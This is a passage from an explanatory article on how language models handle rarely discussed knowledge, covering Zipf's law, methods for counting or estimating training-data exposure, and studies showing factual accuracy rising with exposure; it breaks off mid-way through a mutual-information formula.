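# Measuring how language models perform on knowledge that is rarely discussed online

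## What it means for knowledge to be rare in training data

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text, mostly from the web, and write text in reply to questions or instructions. Some facts, skills and languages occur millions of times in these collections, while others occur once or never. How well a model handles a subject depends partly on how much of the text covers it. To study that dependence, researchers first have to define "rare", because a model can fail to answer a question correctly for several largely unrelated reasons.

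### Pretraining and stored knowledge

Training begins with a stage called pretraining, and the text used in it is the pretraining corpus. Much of the raw text comes from web archives such as those of Common Crawl, a non-profit whose November 2026 release alone holds 2.2 billion pages.

During pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, to every token, which is a word or a piece of one). The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually followed. If the passage runs "Dante was born in Florence" and the model gave "Florence" a probability of 1%, the penalty is 4.6; at 90%, it would be about 0.1. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. OpenAI's *Why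 language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that no statement in this process is labeled true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent text.

Language models acquire factual knowledge as a by-product of learning to predict text. A model that reliably completes "Dante was born in" with "Florence" must store that fact in some form in its parameters. The fact remains there after training, when the model no longer has access to the corpus, so the model can answer questions without documents. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) tested this stored knowledge with closed-book questions, which a model must answer without documents or search, such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" Many products now add retrieval, in which a search system finds relevant documents and gives them to the model, making the task closer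 to reading than to remembering.

### Zipf's law, the head and the tail

In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. The second word has roughly half the count of the first, and the third about two fifths. Linguists call the regularity behind this Zipf's law, after George Kingsley Zipf, who described it in the 1930s, although *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) traces it to a publication by Estoup in 1916. In its simplest form the law makes the frequency of an item inversely proportional to its rank:

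f(r) = C / r

Here r is the item's rank, counting from the most common to the rarest, and C is the count of the most common item. Real text follows the formula only approximately, but a made-up example shows how steep the curve is. Suppose a corpus mentions a million different people, the most famous has a million mentions, and the law holds exactly.

| Rank of the person | Mentions | Share of all mentions going to this person and everyone ranked higher |
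|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 7% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 52% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 100% |

In this imaginary corpus, the 1,000 most famous of the million people receive just over half of the mentions, while about 900,000 people have ten or fewer each. The few items that occur often make up the head of the distribution, and the many that each occur rarely make up the long tail, which here contains most of the people but accounts for less than half of the text.

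Names in a real corpus behave in much the same way. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the corpus behind OLMo-2, a family of models whose training text is public. China has 441 million mentions, France 211.5 million, Brazil 67.3 million and Luxembourg 6.8 million. Luxembourg is well down the list of countries, but it is hardly obscure, and compared with a village poet it belongs in the head. The curve has no natural point where the head ends, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, concede that the field has no single agreed definition. It is usually clearer to speak of exposure, meaning how often something occurs in a model's training text, and to give the number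 or explain how it was estimated.

### Facts, skills and whole domains

A single fact, a skill, or an entire domain can be rare in training data, and the consequences for a model are likely to differ among the three.

A minor poet's birthplace is a rare fact because it may appear in only one entry in a regional encyclopaedia, whereas thousands of pages may connect Dante with Florence.

A rare skill is a procedure that people seldom carry out in writing. A shift cipher, for example, replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so "dog" becomes "qbt" with a shift of 13 and "pas" with a shift of 12. The decoding procedure is the same for both except for the size of the shift. But people on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions, as *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains,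 and a shift of 12 has no such use. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) report that the shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in internet text.

A sparse region of the training text is a subject, task type or language on which the text contains little. For example, Kalamang, a Papuan language of the Karas Islands in West Papua, is a very sparse region. Its vocabulary, its grammar, and every fact or skill that someone might express in it are all scarce in the text.

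Facts differ from skills in whether other text in the corpus can help a model learn them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) formally defines arbitrary facts as those where the correct answer to each question is drawn uniformly at random from a set of possible answers, independently of the answers to all other questions. Birthdays come close to this. Someone who has memorized every birthday in a city except one has learned nothing about the missing one, and a guess will be right about once in 365 tries. If the date appears only in a single obituary, a model that did not store it from there cannot work it out. Spelling is different because it follows patterns that recur across millions of other words.

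Most real facts are less arbitrary than birthdays. A poet with a Finnish name who wrote in Finnish was probably born in Finland, so a model can guess the country without having stored anything about the poet, and it might get a fair number of such guesses right. The name and language are much less useful for guessing the village. The claim that facts "can only be stored" is therefore strictly true only of the part of a fact that nothing else predicts, which is often the part being tested in questions about names, dates and places.

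A model may be able to apply a skill in a form it never saw in training. The rule for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, multiply by 9/5 and add 32, appears all over the web. Multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 has no use that anyone writes about, but a model that has learned to multiply fractions and to add has all the pieces. There is some evidence that models assemble skills from shared material. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) traced the training documents behind a model's output and found that the same documents tended to influence many calculations of one type, whereas each factual question was influenced by a mostly distinct set. Having the pieces does not guarantee that a model can combine them, so this has to be tested.

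Domains mix arbitrary facts with rules that generalize. One Kalamang sentence in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) is "Bal se sorat koraru", which means "The dog has bitten the fish". The word "bal" (dog) is arbitrary, and nobody could infer its meaning from English or Indonesian. The ending "-at" on "sor" (fish) marks the object of the verb, and it also appears on "an" (me) in another sentence. A learner who understands the ending from "sorat" can apply it to any noun. A model may therefore score low on a rare language because it lacks the vocabulary, the grammar, or both, and the score alone doesn't show which.

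### What rarity is not

It is easy to run rarity in the training text together with other properties that also produce wrong answers.

Something common in the world can be rare online. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, a benchmark of thirty languages, list Tagalog with roughly 80 million speakers and 0.010% of the pages in a Common Crawl archive, and Icelandic with 0.37 million speakers and 0.038%. Icelandic therefore has about 800 times as many pages per speaker. They attribute this to the Philippine internet being largely in English. A model's exposure to a language thus depends much more on who writes on the web, and in which language, than on how many people speak it.

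Rarity is also different from difficulty. Anyone with the right encyclopaedia can easily look up the minor poet's birthplace. Kandpal and colleagues report that human annotators who were given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, perhaps because those questions were simpler and the articles shorter. Questions about widely discussed topics can also be difficult. The web is full of writing about cryptography, but decrypting a message without the key requires a computation that, if the cipher is sound, no program can carry out in a reasonable time. Kalai and colleagues list this kind of computational hardness as a cause of error separate from missing facts.

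Whether new information counts as rare is more contested. If an election is held a month after the training cutoff, the date at which the corpus ends, the corpus won't include the winner. In their survey, Badhe and colleagues count such facts as part of the long tail and call them the "New Tail". The model lacks the information either way, but the grouping seems unhelpful for measurement. The poet's birthplace has low exposure in the corpus, while the election result has none, even though it may be among the most discussed facts on the web within a week. A bigger model trained on the same corpus might retain facts about more obscure poets but would have no more information about the election. Old events that few people digitised or discuss today, which the survey calls the "Forgotten Past", are rare in the ordinary sense.

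Finally, some information is secret. A dozen lawyers may know the price in a confidential contract, but no web crawler will reach it. OpenAI names unavailable information as one reason why accuracy on real questions must stay below 100%. The best response to a question about secret information is to abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying "I don't know". If a model gives the right price, the likely explanations are a lucky guess, an inference from public clues, or a leak.

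### Memorization and generalization

A model can arrive at a correct answer either by memorization, reproducing something it stored during training, or by generalization, applying a pattern to a case it has not seen. Some researchers define memorization more narrowly. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) reports that a prominent definition covers only word-for-word reproduction of training text. The broader sense is more useful for rare knowledge, because a model that gives a poet's village in a new sentence has still relied on a stored fact.

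Language needs both. English speakers form "jumped" from "jump" by rule and simply remember that "go" becomes "went"; they add numbers by rule and remember the capital of France. The examples come from Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, who turned the contrast into a small mathematical model. Each training example is a list x of d random numbers with a label y, either +1 or −1. With probability 1 − ε, a hidden rule sets the label:

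y = sign(w · x / √d)

The weights w are the same for every example and hidden from the learner. With probability ε, a coin toss rather than the rule sets an example's label, and these randomly labeled examples are the "facts". The learner is not told which examples are facts. Its memorization error is the share of facts it mislabels when shown them again, and its generalization error is its error rate on new examples that follow the rule.

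The construction shows why the two measures can diverge. No learner can do better than 50% on new examples with coin-toss labels, however well it has learned the rule. The training data also don't show whether an odd label is a fact worth keeping or noise. A language model has roughly the same problem when a surprising claim appears only once in its training data, on a single web page. Even so, a learner with enough spare parameters can do well on both measures.

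It is hard to tell from outside whether a model has recalled an answer or generalized to it. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) studies this problem in chess. The rules are the same in every position, but a model can recall good moves in a famous opening, whereas it needs more than recall in a position that has never occurred before. A strong move looks the same in either case. Models can also do something in between, piecing together an answer from several stored passages that partly overlap, as the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes. The same survey reports that factual questions rely most on memorization, and that translation and reasoning involve more generalization. Rare material is useful here because it makes recall a less likely explanation for success.

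Rarity matters to evaluators because ordinary benchmarks mostly take their questions from standardized exams and Wikipedia trivia, which favour well-covered topics. In TriviaQA, a widely used trivia set, Kandpal and colleagues found that the typical question concerns something that occurs between 100 and 100,000 times in the training text. A high score on such a benchmark shows that a model does well on well-covered material, but the average can hide a group of rare cases on which it nearly always fails. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) warns that tests which do not separate memorization from generalization may overstate what a model can safely do. The worry is greatest in fields such as medicine and law, where, as *PhantomBench* (2026) observes, rare terms are common and people turn to a model because they lack expertise. A patient who asks about an unusual disease,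 for example, is unlikely to notice a wrong answer.

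## How exposure is counted or estimated

Researchers can count how often a fact occurs in a model's training text only if they have the text. Most leading developers keep theirs private, so the careful counts come from a few families of open models, such as Pythia, BLOOM and OLMo, whose developers released the training text along with the model. For closed models, researchers estimate exposure from other corpora, from public statistics such as Wikipedia page views, or from the model's own output.

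### Counting documents that mention both entities

A search for the sentence "Dante was born in Florence" would miss most statements of the fact, because writers word it in so many ways. Kandpal and colleagues instead counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Earlier research had found that a text naming both the subject and the object of a fact often states the fact as well. The procedure has three steps:

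1. A program called an entity linker goes through the corpus and matches each name to an entry in a database, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" both lead to the entry for Dante Alighieri. For every entry it stores a list of the documents that mention it.
2. The linker does the same for the question, "In what city was the poet Dante born?", and for the accepted answers, "Florence", "City of Florence" and "Italy". The most common entity among the answers, Florence, becomes the answer entity. If the question names several entities, the program picks the one that shares the most documents with the answer.
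3. The program counts the documents that are on both lists. If Dante is in documents 3, 348, 910 and 2472, and Florence is in 3, 348 and 1032, the count is 2.

To check the counts, Kandpal and colleagues took 300 questions from TriviaQA, picked one of the counted documents for each at random, and read it. About aeach third (33%) of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% were partly relevant, like a page that names the architect of the Chrysler Building but doesn't mention that it was the world's tallest brick building in 1930. The other 40% didn't help answer the question.

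This error hardly matters for a widely discussed fact, but it matters much more for a rare one. If only a third of 3,000 counted documents contain the answer, that still leaves about 1,000. If there are only three counted documents, each with a 33% chance of containing the answer, there is about a 30% chance that none of them does, assuming that the errors are independent and that the rate is the same for rare facts.

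The check also covered only documents the program had found, so it doesn't estimate how many the program missed. Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with a count of zero as probable linking errors. That was reasonable for their purposes, but it removes the questions on which a model has had the least exposure.

Counting the documents that mention Dante is simpler than counting those that mention both Dante and Florence. Across all questions, accuracy rises with this single-entity count, but the relationship disappears among pairs that occur together in fewer than five documents. Well-known entities tend to share documents with many other entities, so the single-entity count is usually a fair approximation of the pair count. It is a poor one for obscure facts about famous people. For example, a huge number of pages mention Dante, but hardly any name a man who once lent him money.

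Counting by document can also overstate how often a model sees two names together, because training programs cut long documents into shorter sequences. If a document mentions Dante on the first page and Florence on the fiftieth, the model may never process the two names together. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted pairs within the training sequences of an OLMo model, searching about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms. Their counts came to about 94% of the whole-document counts, so counting by document seems good enough for most purposes.

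### Searching the text itself

The other approach is to skip the entity linker and count a string of words directly. Reading through trillions of tokens for every query would be far too slow, so search tools build an index first. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, used a structure called a suffix array. The program takes every position in the corpus, considers the text from that position to the end, and sorts all of these "suffixes" alphabetically. For the text "the dog saw the cat near the dog", the sorted list looks like this:

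| Place in the sorted list | Starts at word | Text from that word onward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | cat near the dog |
| 2 | 8 | dog |
| 3 | 2 | dog saw the cat near the dog |
| 4 | 6 | near the dog |
| 5 | 3 | saw the cat near the dog |
| 6 | 4 | the cat near the dog |
| 7 | 7 | the dog |
| 8 | 1 | the dog saw the cat near the dog |

Every occurrence of a phrase begins a suffix, and sorting puts these suffixes next to each other. "The dog" takes up places 7 and 8 in the sorted list, so it occurs twice. To count a phrase, the program finds only the first and last matching places by repeatedly halving the list. For 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes about 40 halvings, and an average count takes less than 20 milliseconds. The index stores only the text and the starting positions of the suffixes.

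Later tools extended this approach. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compresses the index to 44% of the size of the text, which made it possible to cover 46 terabytes, including three Common Crawl releases from early 2025. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) start from a model's answer and find the passages in it that appear word for word in the model's training data, including data from later training stages. They warn that a match does not show that the matching document caused the answer.

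Exact search counts a string correctly, but that count may be a poor measure of how often the fact appears. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) searched 1.4 trillion tokens of educational web text and found "olympics gold medalist" 838 times. But "olympic gold medalist" occurs 95,816 times, and the British spelling, "olympic gold medallist", occurs another 22,506 times. Searching only for the first phrase would underestimate exposure by a factor of more than a hundred.

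Their tool also retrieves near matches by representing words as lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. It still does not connect "U.S." with "United States". It also returns "olympics silver medalist" as a near match, which is a different fact, so somebody has to check the results before counting them.

Names cause the same trouble, since an article about an American football player may call his team "the Buffalo Bills", "Buffalo" or just "the team". *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labeled such mentions throughout English Wikipedia, using hyperlinks, an entity linker and a program that identifies what phrases like "the team" refer to. In a test on 1,000 entities, searching by label found more correct passages than string search for 66% to 80% of the entities, depending on the type of string search.

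Adding nicknames and short forms to the string search made it worse, because "Buffalo" is also a city and an animal. As the searches returned more passages, the share that concerned the entity fell to 27% for the string search with added names but stayed above 97% for the labels. However, hyperlinks are the most useful source of labels, and most web text is not linked as carefully as Wikipedia. The labeled corpus has 3.6 billion tokens, and current training corpora are thousands of times larger.

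String search is least suitable for skills. Programmers can rename every variable in a piece of code without changing what it does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that such renaming breaks up the long exact matches OLMoTrace relies on, making OLMoTrace far worse than a competing method at locating the source of passages longer than 15 tokens. The rule for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit would also be hard to count, since people write it with "9/5", with "1.8", or as a worked example with no formula.

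A slower alternative is to have another language model read the documents. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) did this in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* for TriviaQA questions and Pythia's training data. They first retrieved documents containing the answer and the question's key terms, and a language model judged whether any of up to 100 documents was sufficient to answer the question. If none was, they retrieved the ten passages closest in meaning to the question and had the model judge those. The model agreed with human annotators 82.8% of the time, compared with 89.5% agreement between the annotators.

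This method records only whether the search found a supporting document for each question, not how many exist, but it covers the cases with a count of zero that Kandpal and colleagues had to discard. The search found no supporting document for about 5% of the questions in the test set. Some of these questions probably do have one that ranked below the top ten results.

### Popularity proxies for closed models

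When the corpus is private, researchers can use a popularity proxy, which is a public statistic used in place of the unknown count. For people and places, this is usually Wikipedia page views or the number of links an entity has in a knowledge graph such as Wikidata, a public database of entities and the relations between them. The proxy may be citations for academics and the number of public code repositories for programming languages.

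Proxies are usable because largely the same topics are common in different collections of text. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each TriviaQA question in five corpora and compared the orderings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The four large corpora, which all contain web text, correlated with one another at 0.94 to 0.97 and with Wikipedia at 0.87 to 0.91. A public corpus can therefore give a reasonable ordering for a private one. For GPT-3, whose training data OpenAI had not released, Kandpal and colleagues scaled counts from a small public corpus up to the presumed size of the private one.

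These correlations come from English trivia questions with at least one relevant document, and most such questions are about well-covered subjects. The corpora also partly overlap (the Pile includes Wikipedia). The high correlations are therefore weak evidence that a proxy works for obscure subjects, where it would be most useful.

In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted how often entities' names appeared in the 7.4 trillion tokens of text used to train two Olmo 3 models. For each of five types of entity (people, locations, organizations, works of art and products), they took 5,000 random entities from Wikidata and kept the 200 with the lowest counts and the 200 with the highest. They then asked the models to judge how popular the entities were, either by scoring them from 0 to 1,000 or by choosing the more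 popular of two.

To turn the choices into a ranking, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entity a strength s such that the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

The table shows the rank correlation of each measure with exposure, averaged over the five types, for the larger model with 32 billion parameters.

| Measure | All entities | Least exposed | Most exposed |
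|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Model's score from 0 to 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Model's choices between pairs | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The scores in the first column are inflated because the sample leaves out the middle of the distribution. A measure that separated the two groups perfectly but ordered the entities at random within each would still score 0.75. Page views evidently distinguish famous entities from obscure ones, but they give almost no indication of which obscure entities occur more often. Some of that weakness is to be expected, since the counts within the obscure group cover a narrower range.

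The model's own judgments correlate with exposure, and for rare entities they do so better than page views, though still weakly. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the training text shapes these judgments more than public popularity does. Their results fit that explanation, but they report only correlations with exposure. Comparing the two influences directly would also require the correlation between the judgments and page views.

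Another way to get a measure of familiarity from a model is to look at the probability it gives to a name. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) uses the average log-probability of the tokens in the name:

Fam(e) = (1/L) Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here L is the number of tokens in the name of entity e, and tᵢ is the i-th token. Across 22 models, this measure had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with page views. It probably overestimates exposure for people with common names, since "John Smith" is a likely string no matter which John Smith a question is about.

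Measures that come from the model have a more basic problem when they are used to explain its accuracy. A model may fail to learn a fact that its corpus covers well, and the fact will then look as if it was missing from the corpus. Kusuma and colleagues examined an earlier method that classed a question as unanswerable if the model did not get it right every time. For 94.7% of those questions, they found a document in the training data that contained the answer.

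Citation counts can misjudge a researcher's exposure. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) built 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity to test closed models, choosing institutions and places by page views and computer scientists by citations. Among researchers with similar citation counts, models tended to recognize those whose work had broad impact and often failed to recognize those whose citations came from many incremental papers. Li left out machine learning researchers because their work is so common in training data that citation counts would understate their exposure.

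Asking a model to write the rare questions didn't work either. About 82% of GPT-5's questions fell in the two easiest of seven levels, whatever difficulty Li asked for.

Some developers release a model's parameters but not its training data. For these models, Merullo and colleagues tried to estimate from the parameters how often a subject, such as a country, appeared in the training data with its matching object, such as its largest city. A simple linear function can often reproduce how a model gets from the subject to the object, and it tends to work better for pairs that occur together often. The researchers trained a statistical model on OLMo, where they knew the counts, to predict frequency from how well the linear function worked. They then applied it to GPT-J, whose training corpus is public, so they could check the estimates.

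For single terms, 65% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 31% when guessing the average. The method was barely better than guessing the average for pairs, which researchers need for rare facts. Some individual errors were very large. The method predicted 974,550 occurrences of the constellation Boötes when the true count was 2,817. Princess Diana occurred 27,094 times, but the method predicted 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

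### What the counts leave out

Even a perfect count of the public web would differ from a model's exposure, because developers change the text substantially before and during training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the models that Mozafari and colleagues studied, describes this process in unusual detail. The developers started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filtering for spam, length, language and other properties left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The language filter kept only documents containing English, so a count of Icelandic pages in Common Crawl would be almost useless for estimating how much Icelandic these models processed.

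The developers then used some sources only in part and repeated others:

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens used in pretraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
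| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |

On average, a sentence from a mathematical page therefore appeared in training about eight times as often as a sentence from a general web page. A researcher who counted documents in the original collection would miss this difference.

Other developers choose how often to repeat a document based on how many duplicates it has. According to *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open model, a web document with 2 to 5 copies got a weight of 3, and one with more than 1,000 copies got a weight of 10. This narrows the gap between the head and the tail, since a text with 2,000 copies on the web gets only ten times the weight of a text with one copy.

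Synthetic data, meaning text written by a language model for use in training, also changes the counts. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a set of 486 billion tokens made by rephrasing web pages. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a language model rewrites each real document several times in the style of a Wikipedia article. A fact from one web page can therefore appear in many training documents, worded differently in each. Rephrasing every page equally raises the totals but keeps facts in about the same order from common to rare, while rephrasing only selected pages also changes the order. Outsiders can't tell which of these the developer of a closed model did.

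Finally, developers train models on more data after the main corpus. Late in pretraining, they add collections of questions, mathematics problems and programming exercises, then train the model further on example conversations and on tasks where it gets a reward for good answers. For the largest OLMo 2 model, this last stage contributed 1.6 billion of 4.6 trillion tokens, or about 0.03%, but its share of the tokens is a poor guide to its effect. The Olmo 3 developers kept task data out of the first stage of pretraining partly because it tends to have an outsized effect on evaluation results.

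A search of a public corpus would not reveal training examples that a developer generated. This affects estimates for skills more than for facts, because developers generate examples of tasks that they want a model to do well. For example, shift ciphers with a shift of 12 are rare on the web, but a developer could generate a million of them in an afternoon.

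## How accuracy on facts rises with exposure

Language models answer a factual question more accurately when the fact appears more often in their training text. Researchers first measured this carefully in 2022 and 2023, on models now several generations old, and later studies have found the same pattern in newer models. It is less clear how much of the relationship is causal, why models miss some facts that appear constantly in their training text, and how large a model would have to be to get rare facts right.

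### The first measurements

Kandpal and colleagues compared their document counts with the answers of two families of open models, BLOOM (560 million to 176 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (125 million to 20 billion). Each prompt contained four example questions with answers, followed by the test question. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one. They grouped the questions by number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) and averaged the accuracy in each group.

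The largest BLOOM model's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 25% on questions with about 10 relevant documents to above 55% on those with about 10,000, or roughly 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in exposure. Both model families showed a similar trend on a second set of questions, Natural Questions.

Rare questions are no harder to answer than common ones for someone who has the background text. People given that text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' trend, and GPT-Neo models given the right paragraph followed roughly the human pattern. The rare facts might still be harder to memorize for some reason other than rarity, such as unusual names.

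Most questions in these sets concern fairly well-covered subjects. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA to include more obscure ones. They drew facts at random from Wikidata, covering 16 relations such as occupation, director and country, and turned them into 14,000 questions with fixed templates. They used Wikipedia page views of the person or thing in the question as a proxy for popularity. The best version of GPT-3 answered 35% of all questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 least popular. Open models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters answered 15% and 16% of those correctly.

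Even these low figures include some guesses. Accuracy on questions about a subject's country was high at all levels of popularity, with no clear trend, probably because models can often guess the country from the subject's name. When asked for a color, models often answered "red". The correlation between popularity and a correct answer was about 0.4 for GPT-3 and about 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, so popularity was far from determining whether a model answered a given question correctly.

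*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) divides entities into three groups by popularity, using measures such as votes on a film website. The head contains the most popular entities, which together account for a third of total popularity. The "torso" accounts for the next third, and the tail for the rest. Popularity is so concentrated that 767 film and television titles make up the head, while 7.5 million titles, or 99.94%, fall in the tail. The benchmark has 18,171 questions, divided equally among the three groups, and its instructions let a model answer "unsure".

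| Percentage of correct answers | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, all questions | 40.3 | 33.4 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4, films | 59.3 | 55.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4, books | 22.8 | 24.3 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4, academics | 15.8 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), all questions | 16.2 | 13.2 | 6.1 |

The rows are more informative than the columns, because models differ in how readily they answer "unsure". Accuracy falls from head to tail in every row except the one for books, where it rises slightly before it falls.

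Perhaps more surprisingly, GPT-4 scored just 46% even when Sun and colleagues kept only the most popular tenth of the head. This is probably because a famous entity can have obscure facts. For example, when asked for the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford, GPT-4 answered Balliol, which is also in Oxford. The correct answer is Churchill College, Cambridge.

Sun and colleagues also sorted the questions by how common each question's relation was, such as "author of" or "sister college of", and found no consistent effect on accuracy across models. They suggest this is because a relation's name usually makes its meaning clear, and because databases tend to record rare relations only for well-known entities.

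### Deleting the documents and retraining

All of these results are correlations. To test whether the documents cause the accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues changed the training text:

1. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web text.
2. They grouped TriviaQA questions by their number of relevant documents and drew 100 questions from each group.
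3. For every question they had drawn, they deleted all of its relevant documents from C4. This removed about 30% of the corpus, presumably because some pairs of famous names share a huge number of documents.
4. They trained a second model from scratch on the remaining text, again going through it once.
5. They compared the two models on the questions whose documents they had deleted.

The second model was much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, both models did poorly and the difference was small.

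This is much stronger evidence than a correlation. Both models were tested on the same questions, so question difficulty and unusual names cannot explain why one did worse. The result also supports the counting method, since the documents it identified evidently affected performance.

However, the two models also differed in how long they were trained. With 30% less text, the second model had 30% fewer training steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues therefore looked only at the affected questions, but a shorter training run would lower accuracy on those too, probably most where the first model was most accurate. A third model, trained after deleting a random 30% of the documents, would have separated the effect of shorter training from the effect of removing those particular documents. The effect of shorter training is probably modest, because Kandpal and colleagues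 also report that even a fivefold change in the amount of data usually changes accuracy only a little.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment provides very little evidence about rare facts. If a model already can't answer a question, deleting the relevant documents can't lower its accuracy. With 100 questions in a group, the standard error of each accuracy figure can also be as large as 5 percentage points, which would hide a small loss. The experiment shows that removing thousands of documents about a fact removes the knowledge, but not how much a model would gain if the number of documents rose from 5 to 50.

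### Newer models and better counts

Researchers can measure the correlation more precisely when a model's training text is fully labeled. Gottesman and colleagues trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on their labeled version of Wikipedia and tested them on PopQA. Accuracy correlated more strongly with the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer than with page views or counts of either name alone. This also held for models that other groups had trained on much broader text.

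These small models did far better on common facts than on rare ones. One with 1 billion parameters correctly answered 66% of the questions whose two names often occur together, but only 7.4% of all PopQA questions, most of which concern rare facts. OLMo-2, a model of the same size trained on roughly 200 or more times as much text, scored 74% and 13.9%.

The pattern extends beyond English. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined an OLMo model after about 1.7 trillion tokens of training. Across all the languages tested, the logarithm of a fact's frequency correlated at 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer. The relationship appeared early and strengthened as training continued.

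For recent closed models, researchers have to rely on proxies for exposure. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divided 600 entities into three levels of popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about them. GPT-5.4's recall, meaning the share of the expected facts that it produced, rose from 24% at the lowest level to 29% at the middle level and 39% at the highest. At every level, between 75% and 79% of what it stated was correct. Llama 4 Scout's recall stayed between 6% and 8%, which is so low that popularity had little room to make a difference.

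In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated checker scored each reference from 0 to 1 on whether the work exists and its details are right, and a language model judged whether it was on topic. For 37 of the 38 models, scores were higher on topics with more published work, and the median rank correlation was 0.55.

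The topics also differ in how many works there are to cite. The most common one, climate change, has about 1.2 million, so a model can pick the ten most famous. The rarest, preventing school dropout in rural areas, has 32, so ten references would be almost a third of the total. Listing ten would be hard even if the training text covered all 32 well.

A separate analysis of the citations partly avoids this problem. The references that Llama 3.1 got right had a median of 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The larger model recalled less famous papers, as one would expect if exposure limits what a model of a given size can recall.

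One null result suggests that the relationship does not extend to tasks where the model can read the information it needs in a document. *MemoReason* (2026) tested OLMo-3-7B-Think on questions about 100 documents, first with the real names and then with invented ones. If exposure to the names helped, accuracy should have fallen most on documents with very common names. The correlation was weak and in the other direction (−0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.03). The measure of exposure was crude, because the average count for a whole document depends mostly on its one or two most common names.

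### Frequency and specificity

Models can have low accuracy even on frequently mentioned facts. In *Beyond Scaling*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy was only 4% for completing "Paris is located in" with "Europe", although 3.8 million paragraphs mention both. Accuracy was 66% for placing the headquarters of Csepel SC, a Hungarian sports club, in Budapest, although only 172 paragraphs mention both. The researchers attribute the difference to specificity. "Paris" occurs in 21 million paragraphs and is associated with a great many things, while "Csepel SC" occurs in 398 and has few competing associations.

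To capture this, they borrowed mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells us about another. Let P(s) be the share of documents that mention the subject, P(o) the share that mention the object (the answer), and P(s,o) the share that mention both:

I(s,o) = P(s,o) × log₂( P(s,o) / (P(s) × P(o)) )

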